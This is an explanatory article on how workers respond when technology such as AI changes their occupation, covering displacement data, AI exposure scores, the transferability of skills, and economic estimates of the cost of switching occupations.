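# How workers adjust when technology changes their occupation: switching costs, retraining returns and exit

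## What a technology shock does to an occupation and its workers

When a new technology takes over part of an occupation's work, some workers learn to work with it, some move to another occupation, and some stop working. Labor economists have traced these adjustments among telephone operators, office staff and factory workers. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have begun to do the same for occupations whose work artificial intelligence can perform. They study how quickly people move, what the move costs them, whether retraining pays, and when leaving work becomes the usual response.

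Workers in the same occupation can experience a technology shock very differently. Suppose three firms each employ 100 accountants and buy the same software for matching invoices to payments and drafting routine reports.

One firm keeps all 100 of its accountants. They stop matching invoices and spend that time handling unusual cases, checking the software's output and advising clients. An accountant who was quick with ledgers but awkward with clients is now worse at the job.

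Suppose a firm stops hiring accountants after new software arrives. If a tenth of its accountants retire or leave each year, 59% remain after five years, without any dismissals. This mostly hurts entrants, the people choosing a first occupation after the software arrives, because they find fewer openings. Incumbents, who were already accountants, keep their jobs but also find fewer vacancies if they want to change employers.

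The last firm lays off 41 accountants in one month, which puts them out of work and leaves the firm the same size as the one that stopped hiring.

The software in all three firms is a technology shock, meaning a new technology that changes how much of an occupation's work employers want people to do, or which skills the work needs. Occupational decline is a lasting fall in the number of people employed in an occupation, whether or not anyone loses a job. Accounting as a whole would be in decline if enough employers cut headcount by either route. Displacement is a person's involuntary loss of a job because the employer closes or shrinks, or abolishes the position.

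The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys displaced workers in the United States every two years, uses a similar definition. It counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. For 2023 to 2025, it counted 3.3 million who had worked for their employer for at least three years and another 4.1 million with shorter tenure. None of these reasons is specific to technology, so the totals include both accountants replaced by software and accountants whose employer went bankrupt.

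An occupation can shrink for years with hardly any workers displaced, and a failing firm can displace accountants while other firms are short of them. An occupation's total employment therefore doesn't show how many of its workers were displaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) track US workers using separate series for changes of activity within the same job, the rate at which unemployed people find work, and the rate at which employed people lose it. These series correspond fairly closely to the three firms.

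### Staying, moving and stopping work

When technology changes accounting, people already working as accountants can stay in the occupation and adapt, move to a different one, or stop working. Staying may mean months of learning or a lower wage, and it is possible even after a layoff if another firm still wants accountants. For those who move, how much of their old salary they keep depends partly on skill distance, which measures how much the mix of tasks differs between the two occupations.

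Exit from an occupation is different from exit from work. An accountant exits the occupation by leaving accounting for any destination, including a better job. Exit from work means leaving employment for unemployment, disability benefits, retirement or some other form of inactivity. An accountant who retires does both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives an accountant becoming a manager as its example of an "occupational transfer", a move few people would consider harmful. Its other category, the "labor force exit", is narrower than exit from work because it excludes unemployed people who are looking for a job.

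The boundaries between unemployment, leaving the labor force and retirement matter most for older workers. In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (2026), Sanzenbacher divides people aged 55 and over who have stopped working into those still looking for a job, those not looking, and those who describe themselves as retired. A laid-off accountant of 60 could move through all three groups in a year with little change in what they do from month to month. Sanzenbacher also notes that some older workers may quit because they do not want to learn AI tools, while others may stay longer because the tools make them more productive and leave them the more engaging tasks.

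Some displaced workers find new jobs, and others leave the labor force. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), 17.0% of long-tenured displaced men and 14.3% of women had left the labor force. The re-employed majority includes people in any kind of job, so a former accountant who now stocks shelves counts as re-employed. Economists call this occupational downgrading, which means re-employment in an occupation that pays less or uses fewer of the worker's skills.

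### Compared with whom?

Suppose a laid-off accountant earned $70,000 before the layoff and earns $70,000 again three years later. Without the layoff, the accountant would probably have had raises, so the loss is the difference between actual earnings and what the accountant would have earned if still employed in the old job. Economists call those hypothetical earnings the counterfactual. Because nobody can observe them, economists estimate them from a comparison group of similar workers whom the shock did not hit.

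An event study makes this comparison year by year. The researcher labels the year of each displaced worker's layoff as year zero and measures the gap between the two groups for some years before and after it. The figures below are invented.

| Year relative to layoff | Displaced accountants | Comparison group | Gap | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | $68,000 | $66,000 | +$2,000 | 0 |
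| −1 | $70,000 | $68,000 | +$2,000 | 0 |
| 0 | $52,000 | $70,000 | −$18,000 | −$20,000 |
| +1 | $60,000 | $72,000 | −$12,000 | −$14,000 |
| +2 | $66,000 | $74,000 | −$8,000 | −$10,000 |
| +3 | $70,000 | $76,000 | −$6,000 | −$8,000 |

The displaced accountants started out earning $2,000 more than the comparison group, so the researcher subtracts that from every later gap. If D is the displaced group's earnings and C is the comparison group's, the effect in year k is (D in year k − D in year −1) − (C in year k − C in year −1). In year 3 that gives (70,000 − 70,000) − (76,000 − 68,000), a loss of $8,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would show no loss that year. Over the four years the losses total $52,000, roughly nine months of the old salary.

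The years before the layoff help show whether the groups are comparable. If the gap between the groups was already widening in years −2 and −1, they were on different paths before the layoff, and the later gap would be weak evidence of its effect. Even if the gap was steady, something else could affect one of the groups in year 0. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the shock. If it consists of bookkeepers whose wages fell because of the same software, the estimate will be too small.

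The comparison group also determines what a study measures, and the resulting estimates can differ widely. Comparing displaced accountants with accountants who kept their jobs measures the cost of losing a job. To measure the cost of occupational decline, a researcher would compare everyone who was an accountant when the software arrived, including those who later left without trouble, with similar people in occupations that did not decline.

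With AI there is usually no layoff date to count from, and almost no occupation is completely unaffected. Researchers often use the launch of ChatGPT as the starting point and compare occupations where AI could do much of the work with occupations where it could do little. Sanzenbacher gives the example of web developers and painters. Web developers tended to have longer careers even before ChatGPT because their work is less physical, so the comparison should test whether that difference changed after the launch. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists several other ways in which exposed occupations may differ from the rest: over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs, and reliance on immigrant workers. Any of these could have changed employment after 2022 even if AI had no effect.

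### How researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI

Researchers sort occupations in this way by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality.

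A task gets the label E1 if a chatbot alone would achieve this, E2 if it would take software built on the model, and E0 if neither would. Each occupation then gets three scores. Alpha is the share of its tasks labeled E1, beta is alpha plus half the share labeled E2, and zeta is alpha plus the full share labeled E2. In most of the calculations, a task that O\*NET lists as core to the occupation has twice the weight of a supplemental one.

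A hypothetical accountant's weighted task list is 20% drafting reports (E1), 40% reconciling accounts inside the client's own systems (E2) and 40% inspecting stock and meeting clients (E0). Alpha is 0.20, beta is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40, and zeta is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. If "exposed" means a score above 0.5, this occupation counts as exposed under zeta but not under beta.

The ratings for real accountants show the same spread. GPT-4's ratings give accountants and auditors a zeta of 100%. Ahn and Carollo, who use GPT-4's beta, put them in the group between 50% and 75%. Together, the two figures imply that less than half of the weighted task list was exposed to a chatbot alone, and that the rest counted as exposed only on the assumption that someone would build the necessary software.

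None of these scores distinguishes between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". Sanzenbacher illustrates the difference with a news editor. AI can correct grammar and check facts, which removes work, but it may also make the editor so much more productive at developing stories that employers want more editors. Which effect is larger depends on demand. If software halves the time needed to prepare a set of accounts, total hours of accounting work fall unless clients order at least twice as many sets. The exposure score is the same in either case because it doesn't measure demand.

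An exposure score does not measure adoption, so Ahn and Carollo add a measure of it, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. They give each worker an exposure score by occupation and an adoption score by industry, because the people who install AI may not be the people whose work it replaces. For example, a firm may hire software engineers to build a chatbot for customer service. On their measures, registered nurses in hospitals have above-average exposure but below-average adoption.

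### Why the scores disagree

Measures of AI exposure disagree partly because they use different data. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that some use O\*NET's task lists, while others use different O\*NET variables, such as the abilities a job requires. An AI system that recognizes speech well but has no physical strength can score quite differently on the two types of measure. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report that when Morgan Frank and colleagues compared a decade of such measures, the individual scores were only weakly correlated, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

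Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical tasks to newer AI models and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* puts the range at 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. The two models are of much the same generation, so progress in AI since 2023 cannot explain this gap.

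Exposure scores also depend on how heavily they count tasks that need software nobody has built yet. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models re-rate the tasks under an updated rubric. They weighted each task by its estimated share of working time and varied the weight on tasks that need further software, integration or image understanding. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

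| Weight on tasks needing more than a chatbot | 2023 scores (GPT-4) | 2026 index | 2026 index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

On the 2023 scores, more than thirteen times as many workers count as exposed in the bottom row as in the top, although what AI can do is the same in both. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", which seems right because it depends on how far ahead the user of the index wants to look.

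The last column is based on actual use. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes what workers are doing with AI from what they could be doing. Usage data show real behavior, but only on one company's platform, so Claude's logs omit lawyers who rely on a specialized legal service. The usage measure also depends partly on GPT-4's 2023 ratings, because Anthropic sets it to zero for any task GPT-4 rated E0, however often people use Claude for it.

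Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* goes further and argues that nobody can yet know whether the exposure scores are correct. Usage logs can partly check whether people use AI for a task, but not what then happens to their jobs. Eloundou and colleagues themselves raised a deeper problem, that an occupation may not divide into separate tasks at all. For example, an accountant may spot fraud while doing tedious work with receipts, and it is hard to list that as a separate task.

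The raters who produced the 2023 scores also had a chatbot in mind. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An accountant who qualified in the year ChatGPT appeared still has most of a career ahead, and may have to choose more than once between adapting, changing occupation and leaving work.

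## Why skills lose value in a new occupation

An accountant who changes occupation can use some of their old skills in the new job but not others. Economists call a person's skills and knowledge human capital, because people build them through schooling and work and earn a return on them. They classify human capital by how useful it remains when a person changes jobs.

| Type of human capital | An accountant's example | Where it keeps its value |
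|---|---|---|
| General | Writing clearly, doing arithmetic | Almost any job |
| Firm-specific | Knowing who approves what at this company | The current employer |
| Industry-specific | Knowing how hospitals bill insurers | Other jobs in the same industry |
| Occupation-specific | Knowing the accounting standards | Accounting jobs in any industry |
| Task-specific | Practice at finding errors in figures | Any occupation that uses the task |

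An accountant who has spent ten years in a hospital's billing office has ten years of experience with that employer, in health care, in accounting and in working with figures. The accountant's salary doesn't show which kind of experience the hospital is paying for. To find out, economists follow workers who change one of these, such as their employer, and keep the others.

### Which experience employers pay for

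People who change jobs by choice usually have a better offer, and the raise hides the value of any skills they left behind. Much of this research therefore follows displaced workers. Neal (1995), in *Industry-Specific Human Capital*, used US surveys to compare displaced workers who found a job in their old industry with those who switched. Workers with long experience and long tenure lost more pay by switching. Among those who stayed in the industry, years with the old employer raised pay at the new one about as much as years with a current employer seem to raise pay in ordinary wage data. If those years had taught mostly firm-specific skills, the new employer would have had no reason to pay for them.

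*Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* used two long-running US surveys that follow the same people from year to year. An earlier analysis of one of them had estimated that ten years with one employer raised wages by about 25%. Once the paper accounted for each worker's years in the industry, the return to staying with one employer almost vanished in both surveys, although the result varied between groups of occupations.

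Industry experience is also hard to separate from occupational experience, since someone with ten years in an industry has often spent them in one occupation. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that industry and employer tenure explained little of a worker's wage once they accounted for time in the occupation. Five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12% to 20% higher. *Industry- and occupation-specific human capital* also finds, among workers who lost their jobs when firms closed, that skills were more specific to occupations than to industries. Workers who changed both took the largest pay cuts.

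Counting changes of occupation can overstate how much skill workers lose. About a fifth of US workers changed detailed occupation each year from the 1970s to the 1990s, which would imply an enormous yearly loss if skills were specific to each occupation. But *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance and Specific Human Capital* (Robinson, 2011) points out that many of those moves are promotions or steps into nearly identical work. Occupation codes also don't show that a carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker has changed work less than one who becomes a baker.

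*Human Capital Specificity* (Poletaev and Robinson, 2008) estimates how much of four basic skills each job uses, based on job analysts' ratings of thousands of jobs in the US government's Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Displaced workers' wage losses were more closely related to changes in this mix of skills than to changes of industry or occupation code. Across the surveys from 1984 to 2010, displaced workers who returned to their old occupation lost 5% of their wages on average. Those who changed occupation but used similar skills lost 9%, and those whose new jobs used substantially different skills lost 17%.

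Changing industry can still matter to someone who uses the same basic skills. A salesperson can take a talent for selling to a new industry, but has to learn the new products and find new customers. Robinson uses this example to distinguish broad skills from the narrower knowledge that people build on them.

### Measuring the distance between two occupations

To put a number on how similar two occupations are, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used a German survey that asked about 30,000 employees in each of four waves whether they performed any of 19 tasks, such as repairing, selling or teaching. For each of 64 occupations they listed the share of workers who did each task. They then calculated the skill distance between occupations *a* and *b* as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

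distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The term a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance runs from 0 for two occupations with the same mix of tasks to 1 for two with no task in common.

Suppose there are only three tasks: advising people, working with figures and handling goods. Accountants have task shares of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), tax advisers (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and shelf stockers (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). For accountants and tax advisers, a · b is 0.06 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.49. The lengths of the two vectors are 0.735 and 0.678, which multiply to 0.498, so the cosine is 0.98 and the distance about 0.02. For accountants and shelf stockers, a · b is 0.17 and the lengths multiply to 0.597, so the cosine is 0.28 and the distance about 0.72. The scale is a convention, so halving every distance, to 0.01 and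 0.36 here, would not change which occupations are close.

In the German data, the average distance between occupations is 0.24. Paper and pulp processing is closest to printing, at 0.002. The longest possible move is from banking to unskilled construction work, at 0.93.

Gathmann and Schönberg assume that a worker who changes occupation keeps a fraction of past task experience equal to one minus the distance between the two occupations. By that rule, an accountant with ten years' experience would bring 9.8 years of useful task experience to tax advice and 2.8 to shelf stocking. They tested the idea on social security records for more than 100,000 workers in Germany between 1975 and 2001, keeping only men who had never worked in the east. Workers moved to much closer occupations than if they had picked jobs at random. Pay in the old occupation also predicted pay in the new one better when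 the two were close. Among university graduates, the correlation was 0.37 for the closest tenth of moves and about 0.15 for the most distant tenth.

For graduates who had lost their jobs in plant closures, an extra year in the occupation was worth about 1% in wages and an extra year of relevant task experience about 2.3%. A graduate displaced after ten years therefore loses roughly 10% with any change of occupation, plus part of the 23% from task experience. That part depends on the distance between the two occupations, meaning how much their tasks differ. It is about 2 points for a move at the 10th percentile of distance and 20 points for one at the 90th, which makes the total loss 12% for the shorter move and 30% for the longer one. The true losses are probably larger, because the calculation leaves out how well the old job had suited the worker.

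How much of the return to experience comes from the occupation and how much from its tasks is less certain than the difference between near and distant moves. When Gathmann and Schönberg corrected for people choosing their occupations, using all workers who changed firms, the return to time in the occupation turned negative for graduates and the return to task experience rose. In the draft of their paper, task-specific skills account for at least 40% of graduates' wage growth from accumulated skills. In the published version, *How general is human capital?* (2010), they account for up to 52% of overall wage growth.

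### What the distance leaves out

Skill distance is the same in both directions. A plant manager who becomes a shift supervisor moves as far as a supervisor who makes the reverse move, but only the manager is likely to take a pay cut. Robinson found that displaced workers moved about as far as job changers in general. Displaced workers typically moved into jobs that used their skills at a lower level, while the moves of job changers as a whole were level or slightly upward. Part of the wage loss after a distant move may therefore come from moving to a lower-level job rather than from using different skills.

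The German survey cannot separate these possibilities well because it asked whether people did a task, not how difficult their version of it was. A junior clerk who checks expense claims and an auditor who checks a bank's accounts could give the same answers. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles does measure levels, with analysts' scores for mathematical ability, finger dexterity and dozens of other requirements. Robinson reduced these scores to four factors that roughly correspond to general intelligence, fine motor skill, physical strength and visual skill. His distance measure rises with the difference in each factor, so two jobs with the same mix of skills can still be far apart if one requires much more of them.

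The task lists do not include licenses. A paralegal may do much of the same research and drafting as a lawyer, but cannot represent a client in court without first qualifying as one. The time and fees this takes are part of the switching cost, even when the skill distance is short.

People who stay in their occupation can also have a lot to learn. Robinson's measure gives them a distance of zero by definition, but the catalog lists 12,741 jobs within about 500 occupations. A random move between two jobs in the same occupation covers about half the distance of a random move between occupations.

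### Skills that age while the worker stays put

A worker's skills can also lose value without a change of occupation. In the early 1900s, American glass manufacturers brought in a machine that made glass in large cylinders and needed skilled operators instead of skilled hand blowers. By 1905 many hand plants had closed and blowers' wages had fallen by 40%, according to a historical account that Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) cite in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*.

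Economists use the term vintage human capital for skills that are specific to one generation, or vintage, of a technology. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) presents a model in which each technology requires its own skills and workers are spread over several vintages at once. In this model, the use of a new technology peaks some time after it appears.

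In the model in *Vintage human capital and learning curves* (2014), beginners and experts who use the same technology make each other more productive, so an old technology with many experts still attracts some newcomers. Experienced workers in the model always earn more than beginners, but their advantage shrinks as the technology ages.

The best evidence on how such losses fall on individual workers comes from patents. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 sort the tasks of each US occupation into routine and non-routine ones. They then picked out breakthrough patents, the tenth that scored highest for being unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones, and compared their wording with that of the tasks. A patent worded similarly to an occupation's routine tasks counts as labor-saving for that occupation. One worded similarly to its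 non-routine tasks counts as labor-augmenting, which means it should make the workers more productive. The same patent can be both, like the one for copying DNA in a test tube, which is labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for laboratory technicians.

Firms in different industries patent different things, so two people in the same occupation can have different exposure in the same year. Kogan and colleagues linked the patents to tax records of individual earnings between 1978 and 2016. They compared workers of the same age with similar past earnings whose combinations of occupation and industry were more or less exposed. The records cover people even after they change employer or occupation, which matters because average pay in an occupation can rise just because its lowest-paid workers have left. The table compares a worker at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the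 median.

| Outcome | Labor-saving technology | Labor-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of incumbents, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of entrants, relative to similar incumbents' earlier earnings | No clear effect | +2.4% to +4.1% |

The right-hand column shows that employers spent more on labor in these jobs, mostly by hiring more people, and that newcomers earned more. Surprisingly, people already in the jobs earned less.

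The incumbents who lost most from labor-augmenting technology were older or well paid. Workers aged 25 to 35 lost almost nothing, while those aged 45 to 55 did 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points worse than the youngest. Pay made a bigger difference than age: workers who earned less than the median for their occupation and industry were unaffected, but those in the top 5% lost 4.6% of their earnings over five years. Labor-saving technology cut earnings by similar amounts at every age, pay and education level.

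A few people lose much more than these averages. Kogan and colleagues can't observe layoffs directly, so they treat job loss as involuntary when a worker changed employer and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth that year. By this measure, high exposure to labor-saving technology raised the chance of involuntary job loss by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. That small increase explains about half of the average fall in earnings. Among the best-paid workers exposed to labor-augmenting technology, job loss explains almost three-quarters of the average fall.

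### Why better tools can lower an expert's pay

A worker's earnings depend on how much relevant skill they have and how much employers pay for each unit of it. A new technology can raise that price while reducing the amount of relevant skill an experienced worker has.

Suppose two accountants use the same software. The senior one has 120 units of skill and the junior one has 80, and each unit pays $600 a year, so they earn $72,000 and $48,000. A new system raises the pay per unit to $660, but both accountants have to start again and end up with 100 units, the average of their old levels. Each now earns $66,000. Their combined pay rises by a tenth, but the senior accountant earns $6,000 a year less than before.

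The model that Kogan and colleagues fit to their results works in a similar way, except that only some workers have to start again, and more of them do when the technology changes a lot. It adds this term to the change in an incumbent's log earnings:

−(β + ω × (s − s̄)) × ξ

Here ξ is exposure to labor-augmenting technology, s is the log of the worker's skill with the old technology, and s̄ is the occupation's average s. The constant β is a loss that all incumbents share, and ω measures how strongly the new technology reshuffles their skills. A worker with average skill loses β × ξ, and the loss grows with s. Higher demand for the occupation's work counteracts this loss, so the net effect can be a gain for beginners and a loss for experts.

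Kogan and colleagues infer s from workers' age and their pay relative to coworkers, rather than observing it directly, and high pay can also reflect luck or a generous employer. Luck alone would not produce the pattern, because they compare people with similar earnings histories but different exposure. The result also holds when they rank workers by pay relative to their firm's average. The evidence on entrants is weaker, since it comes from a small sample of people who chose to move into the exposed jobs, perhaps because they already had the right skills.

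Incumbent workers can also gain from innovation elsewhere in their industry. Kogan and colleagues estimate that when an industry's overall exposure to new technology is one standard deviation higher, its workers earn about 2.5% more over the next five years, apart from any effect on their own tasks. An accountant at a firm that automates its warehouse may get a raise as a result. If the firm also replaces its accounting software, a senior accountant may lose more than the raise adds.

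## What it costs to switch occupations, and how the cost is estimated

An accountant whose pay falls when new software arrives could move to a better-paid occupation, but few people do so in any one year. Artuç and McLaren (2012), in *Trade Policy and Wage Inequality*, sorted US workers into five broad occupational groups and found that 95% to 97% of each group were still in it a year later.

If pay is higher in another occupation and few people move there, something must be holding them back. Economists call this the switching cost, meaning the money value of everything that keeps a worker from moving to an occupation that would otherwise be worth more to them. They estimate it by working out how large it would have to be to explain why so few people moved, and rarely by adding up bills for courses and licenses.

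Bartik (2018) applied this reasoning to Americans followed from the 2000 census into the early 2010s. Competition from Chinese imports cut earnings by 4% for people who had been working in the affected areas, and fracking raised earnings by 7% in oil and gas areas. If moving were free, people would have moved until those differences disappeared. Bartik's model explains why they didn't with average costs of several times annual income for changing area, sector and occupation.

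Most such estimates, like Bartik's, come from research on trade shocks. They are useful here because a worker undercut by imports faces many of the same obstacles as one replaced by software. However, many trade studies measure moves between sectors, such as from manufacturing to construction, and an accountant can make that move without changing occupation.

### A model of who moves

The standard method comes from Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren's *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* (2007), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010. The paper models sectors, but the method works the same way for occupations.

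Once a year, a worker in occupation i collects the wage w_i and then decides where to work next. V_j is the expected value of starting next year in occupation j, which includes later wages and the chance to move on again. The worker discounts that value by β, which Artuç and colleagues set at 0.97. Moving costs C, which is the same for everyone. Each worker also has a personal reason to like or dislike each occupation that year, ε, such as boredom or a family's need to relocate. The options are worth:

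staying in i: w_i + βV_i + ε_i

moving to j: w_i + βV_j + ε_j − C

This year's wage appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. The worker moves to j if it is the best option after subtracting C.

The size of the personal shocks depends on ν, the Greek letter nu. Artuç and colleagues assume that the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28ν. They chose it largely for convenience, because the share of workers who pick each option is then proportional to exp(value/ν), leaving ε out of the value. The share who stay is proportional to exp(βV_i/ν), and the share who move to j is proportional to exp((βV_j − C)/ν). Dividing one by the other and taking logs gives:

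log(movers/stayers) = [β(V_j − V_i) − C] / ν

Suppose accountants can choose among ten other occupations, all worth as much as accounting. Each year 1% move to each of the ten and 90% stay. The left-hand side is log(0.01/0.90), or −4.5, and V_j − V_i is zero, so C = 4.5ν.

The number of movers therefore gives only the ratio of C to ν. A small cost with small personal shocks would produce as many movers as a large cost with large shocks. To tell these cases apart, economists measure how strongly movement responds to pay. Suppose one of the ten occupations becomes more attractive by a tenth of a year's pay. The share of accountants moving there rises from 1% to about 1.5% if ν is 0.26 years' pay, but only to about 1.05% if ν is 1.9 years' pay. A weak response therefore implies a large ν and, because the ratio is known, a large C.

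Nobody can observe V directly. But the value of being in j next year is next year's wage plus the value of everything after that, and the number of people who move next year reflects how workers value those later prospects. Artuç and colleagues therefore relate this year's movement to next year's wage gap and next year's movement. They estimate ν from the strength of the link with wages, then use it to calculate C.

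### Estimates in years of pay

Artuç and colleagues used US survey data from 1976 to 2001 on men aged 25 to 64 who worked full time, and sorted them into six sectors. Their basic estimate of C, the average cost of switching sectors, was 13 times average annual pay. It was that high partly because the survey compares a person's current job with their longest job of the previous calendar year, which captures only about five months of movement. Correcting for this cut the estimate to 6.6 times average annual pay.

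Errors in the wage data can also inflate C, because they make workers look less responsive to pay than they are. Averaging the corrected data over five-year blocks to reduce this noise lowered the estimate to 2.8 years. Artuç and colleagues still used 6.6 in their simulations, because the averaged version unrealistically implies that each move takes five years.

For an accountant earning $70,000, a switching cost of 6.6 years' pay is $462,000, which is more than anyone pays to become a tax adviser. The estimate is high because many men changed sector each year but gave little weight to wages when they did.

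Artuç and McLaren extended the model to changes of occupation in their own trade study and estimated much lower costs. Entering white-collar work cost about 1.2 years' average pay for people with some college education and 1.35 years for those without. They say that such a figure "should not be taken literally". It is also imprecise, since the statistical uncertainty in ν alone gives a range of about 0.9 to 2.9 years for workers without college. Changing sector and occupation together cost roughly as much as changing either one.

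The estimated costs fell mainly because Artuç and McLaren allowed for workers' shared likes and dislikes. The earlier study estimated that entering transportation, communications and utilities cost more than eight years' pay, because jobs there paid well but few people took them. If most people dislike the work, few might enter even if the cost of switching were low.

Dix-Carneiro (2014), in *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimated the cost of changing sector in Brazil from records that link workers to their employers. The median cost was 1.4 to 2.7 years' pay, but it varied widely between people. Riker and Swanson (2016), in *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization*, report that this cost was higher for women, older workers and the less educated. The survey also covers a trade study of Denmark by Ashournia and one of many countries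 by Artuç, Lederman and Porto.

The largest estimates of the cost of switching occupations come from early versions of a Danish trade study. Traiberman (2015), *Quantifying the Distributional Implications of Trade*, estimates a median cost of around ten years' income, and the 2017 draft of Traiberman's *Occupations and Import Competition* estimates around five.

| Study | Workers and period | Move | Cost in years of pay |
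|---|---|---|---|
| Artuç and colleagues | US men, 1976–2001 | Between sectors | 6.6 |
| Artuç, Lederman and Porto | US, 1986–2007 | Between sectors | 2.2 |
| Artuç and McLaren | US, 1975–2000 | Into white-collar work | 1.2 to 1.35 |
| Dix-Carneiro | Brazil, 1995–2005 | Between sectors | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Ashournia | Denmark, 1996–2008 | Between sectors | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Traiberman, 2015 draft | Denmark | Between occupations | About 10 |
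| Traiberman, 2017 draft | Denmark | Between occupations | About 5 |

The US estimates alone differ by a factor of more than five, although they describe much the same labor market. Most of this variation probably comes from differences in the models and data rather than in the obstacles workers face.

### Lost experience or a cost of moving?

An accountant who becomes a software developer starts with little relevant experience. If a researcher assumes that the accountant would earn as much as the average developer, the researcher will overestimate the gain from switching, and therefore also the switching cost needed to explain why the accountant stays.

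Suppose an accountant with 12 years left until retirement earns $70,000, and experienced developers earn $90,000. Moving is then worth 12 × $20,000, or $240,000, before discounting. If the accountant stays, the switching cost C must be at least that much. But suppose a new developer starts at $60,000 and gets raises of $3,000 a year until reaching $90,000. The accountant would earn less than before for the first four years, and the move would be worth only $75,000 over the 12 years, so a switching cost of $75,000 would be enough to explain staying.

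*Occupations and Import Competition* (Traiberman, 2019) found that ignoring human capital in this way makes adjustment costs look three times as large as they are. The data in the paper's online appendix include 18.5 million yearly observations of Danish workers. Traiberman used them to estimate what workers gain from experience in each occupation and what they are naturally good at. Someone who always earns near the top of the range in one occupation and near the bottom in another is probably much better suited to the first.

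In *Spotlight Research Faculty*, a summary for New York University, Traiberman uses pay differences between occupations to estimate that switching costs 31% of income on average. Experience and natural aptitude explain more than half of that cost. Workers with similar experience and aptitude still seem to give up as much as 17% of their income by staying in their current occupation. These percentages are gaps in pay, so they aren't directly comparable with the one-time costs in the table.

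Dix-Carneiro also attributes much of the gap between the Brazilian results and Artuç and colleagues' estimate of 6.6 years to including workers' experience. The accountant loses that experience whether or not economists count it as a switching cost, but the distinction matters for policy because a relocation grant or faster licensing wouldn't replace ten years of practice.

### What else the cost contains

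Even after economists account for experience, C is a residual, meaning whatever they need to add to make the model fit. Traiberman prefers to interpret it as the combined cost of searching for a job and retraining. But licensing rules, the trouble of moving house and a dislike of the new work would also reduce the number of people who switch occupations.

The estimated switching cost, C, would also include any mistakes workers make about pay, because the model assumes that they have an accurate idea of what they could expect to earn elsewhere. If accountants stay in accounting because they underestimate what tax advisers earn, their error becomes part of C.

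People who move usually face a cost below C. Their full cost is C + ε_i − ε_j, and they tend to move in a year when they are tired of the old job or have a personal reason to want the new one. In the example with ten equally good occupations, the model implies that the average mover has a net gain of 1.05ν after subtracting C.

The table extends that example to accountants who have no choice. It assumes that the influx of accountants doesn't lower pay in the other occupations. The last column uses Artuç and McLaren's ν of 0.257 years' pay.

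| Which accountants move | Average cost | In years of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Those who choose to | −1.05ν | −0.27 |
| All of them, each to the occupation they like best | 2.2ν | 0.56 |
| All of them, each to an occupation picked at random | 4.5ν | 1.16 |

The experience of people who changed occupation by choice is a poor guide to what a move would cost their colleagues, because displaced workers can't wait for a year when moving is convenient.

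The personal shocks also affect who appears to gain or lose when demand changes. Artuç and colleagues simulated the end of a 30% tariff on manufactured goods. Real wages in manufacturing fell by 22% at first and by about 2.5% in the long run. Even so, manufacturing workers were better off over their lifetimes, because wages rose in other sectors and each worker had some chance of moving there. That result depends on treating the shocks as real benefits to the people who move. Some apparent moves are errors in how the survey coded people's industries, which make ν too large. Some real moves follow layoffs, which the model doesn't include.

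### Which parts a policy could lower

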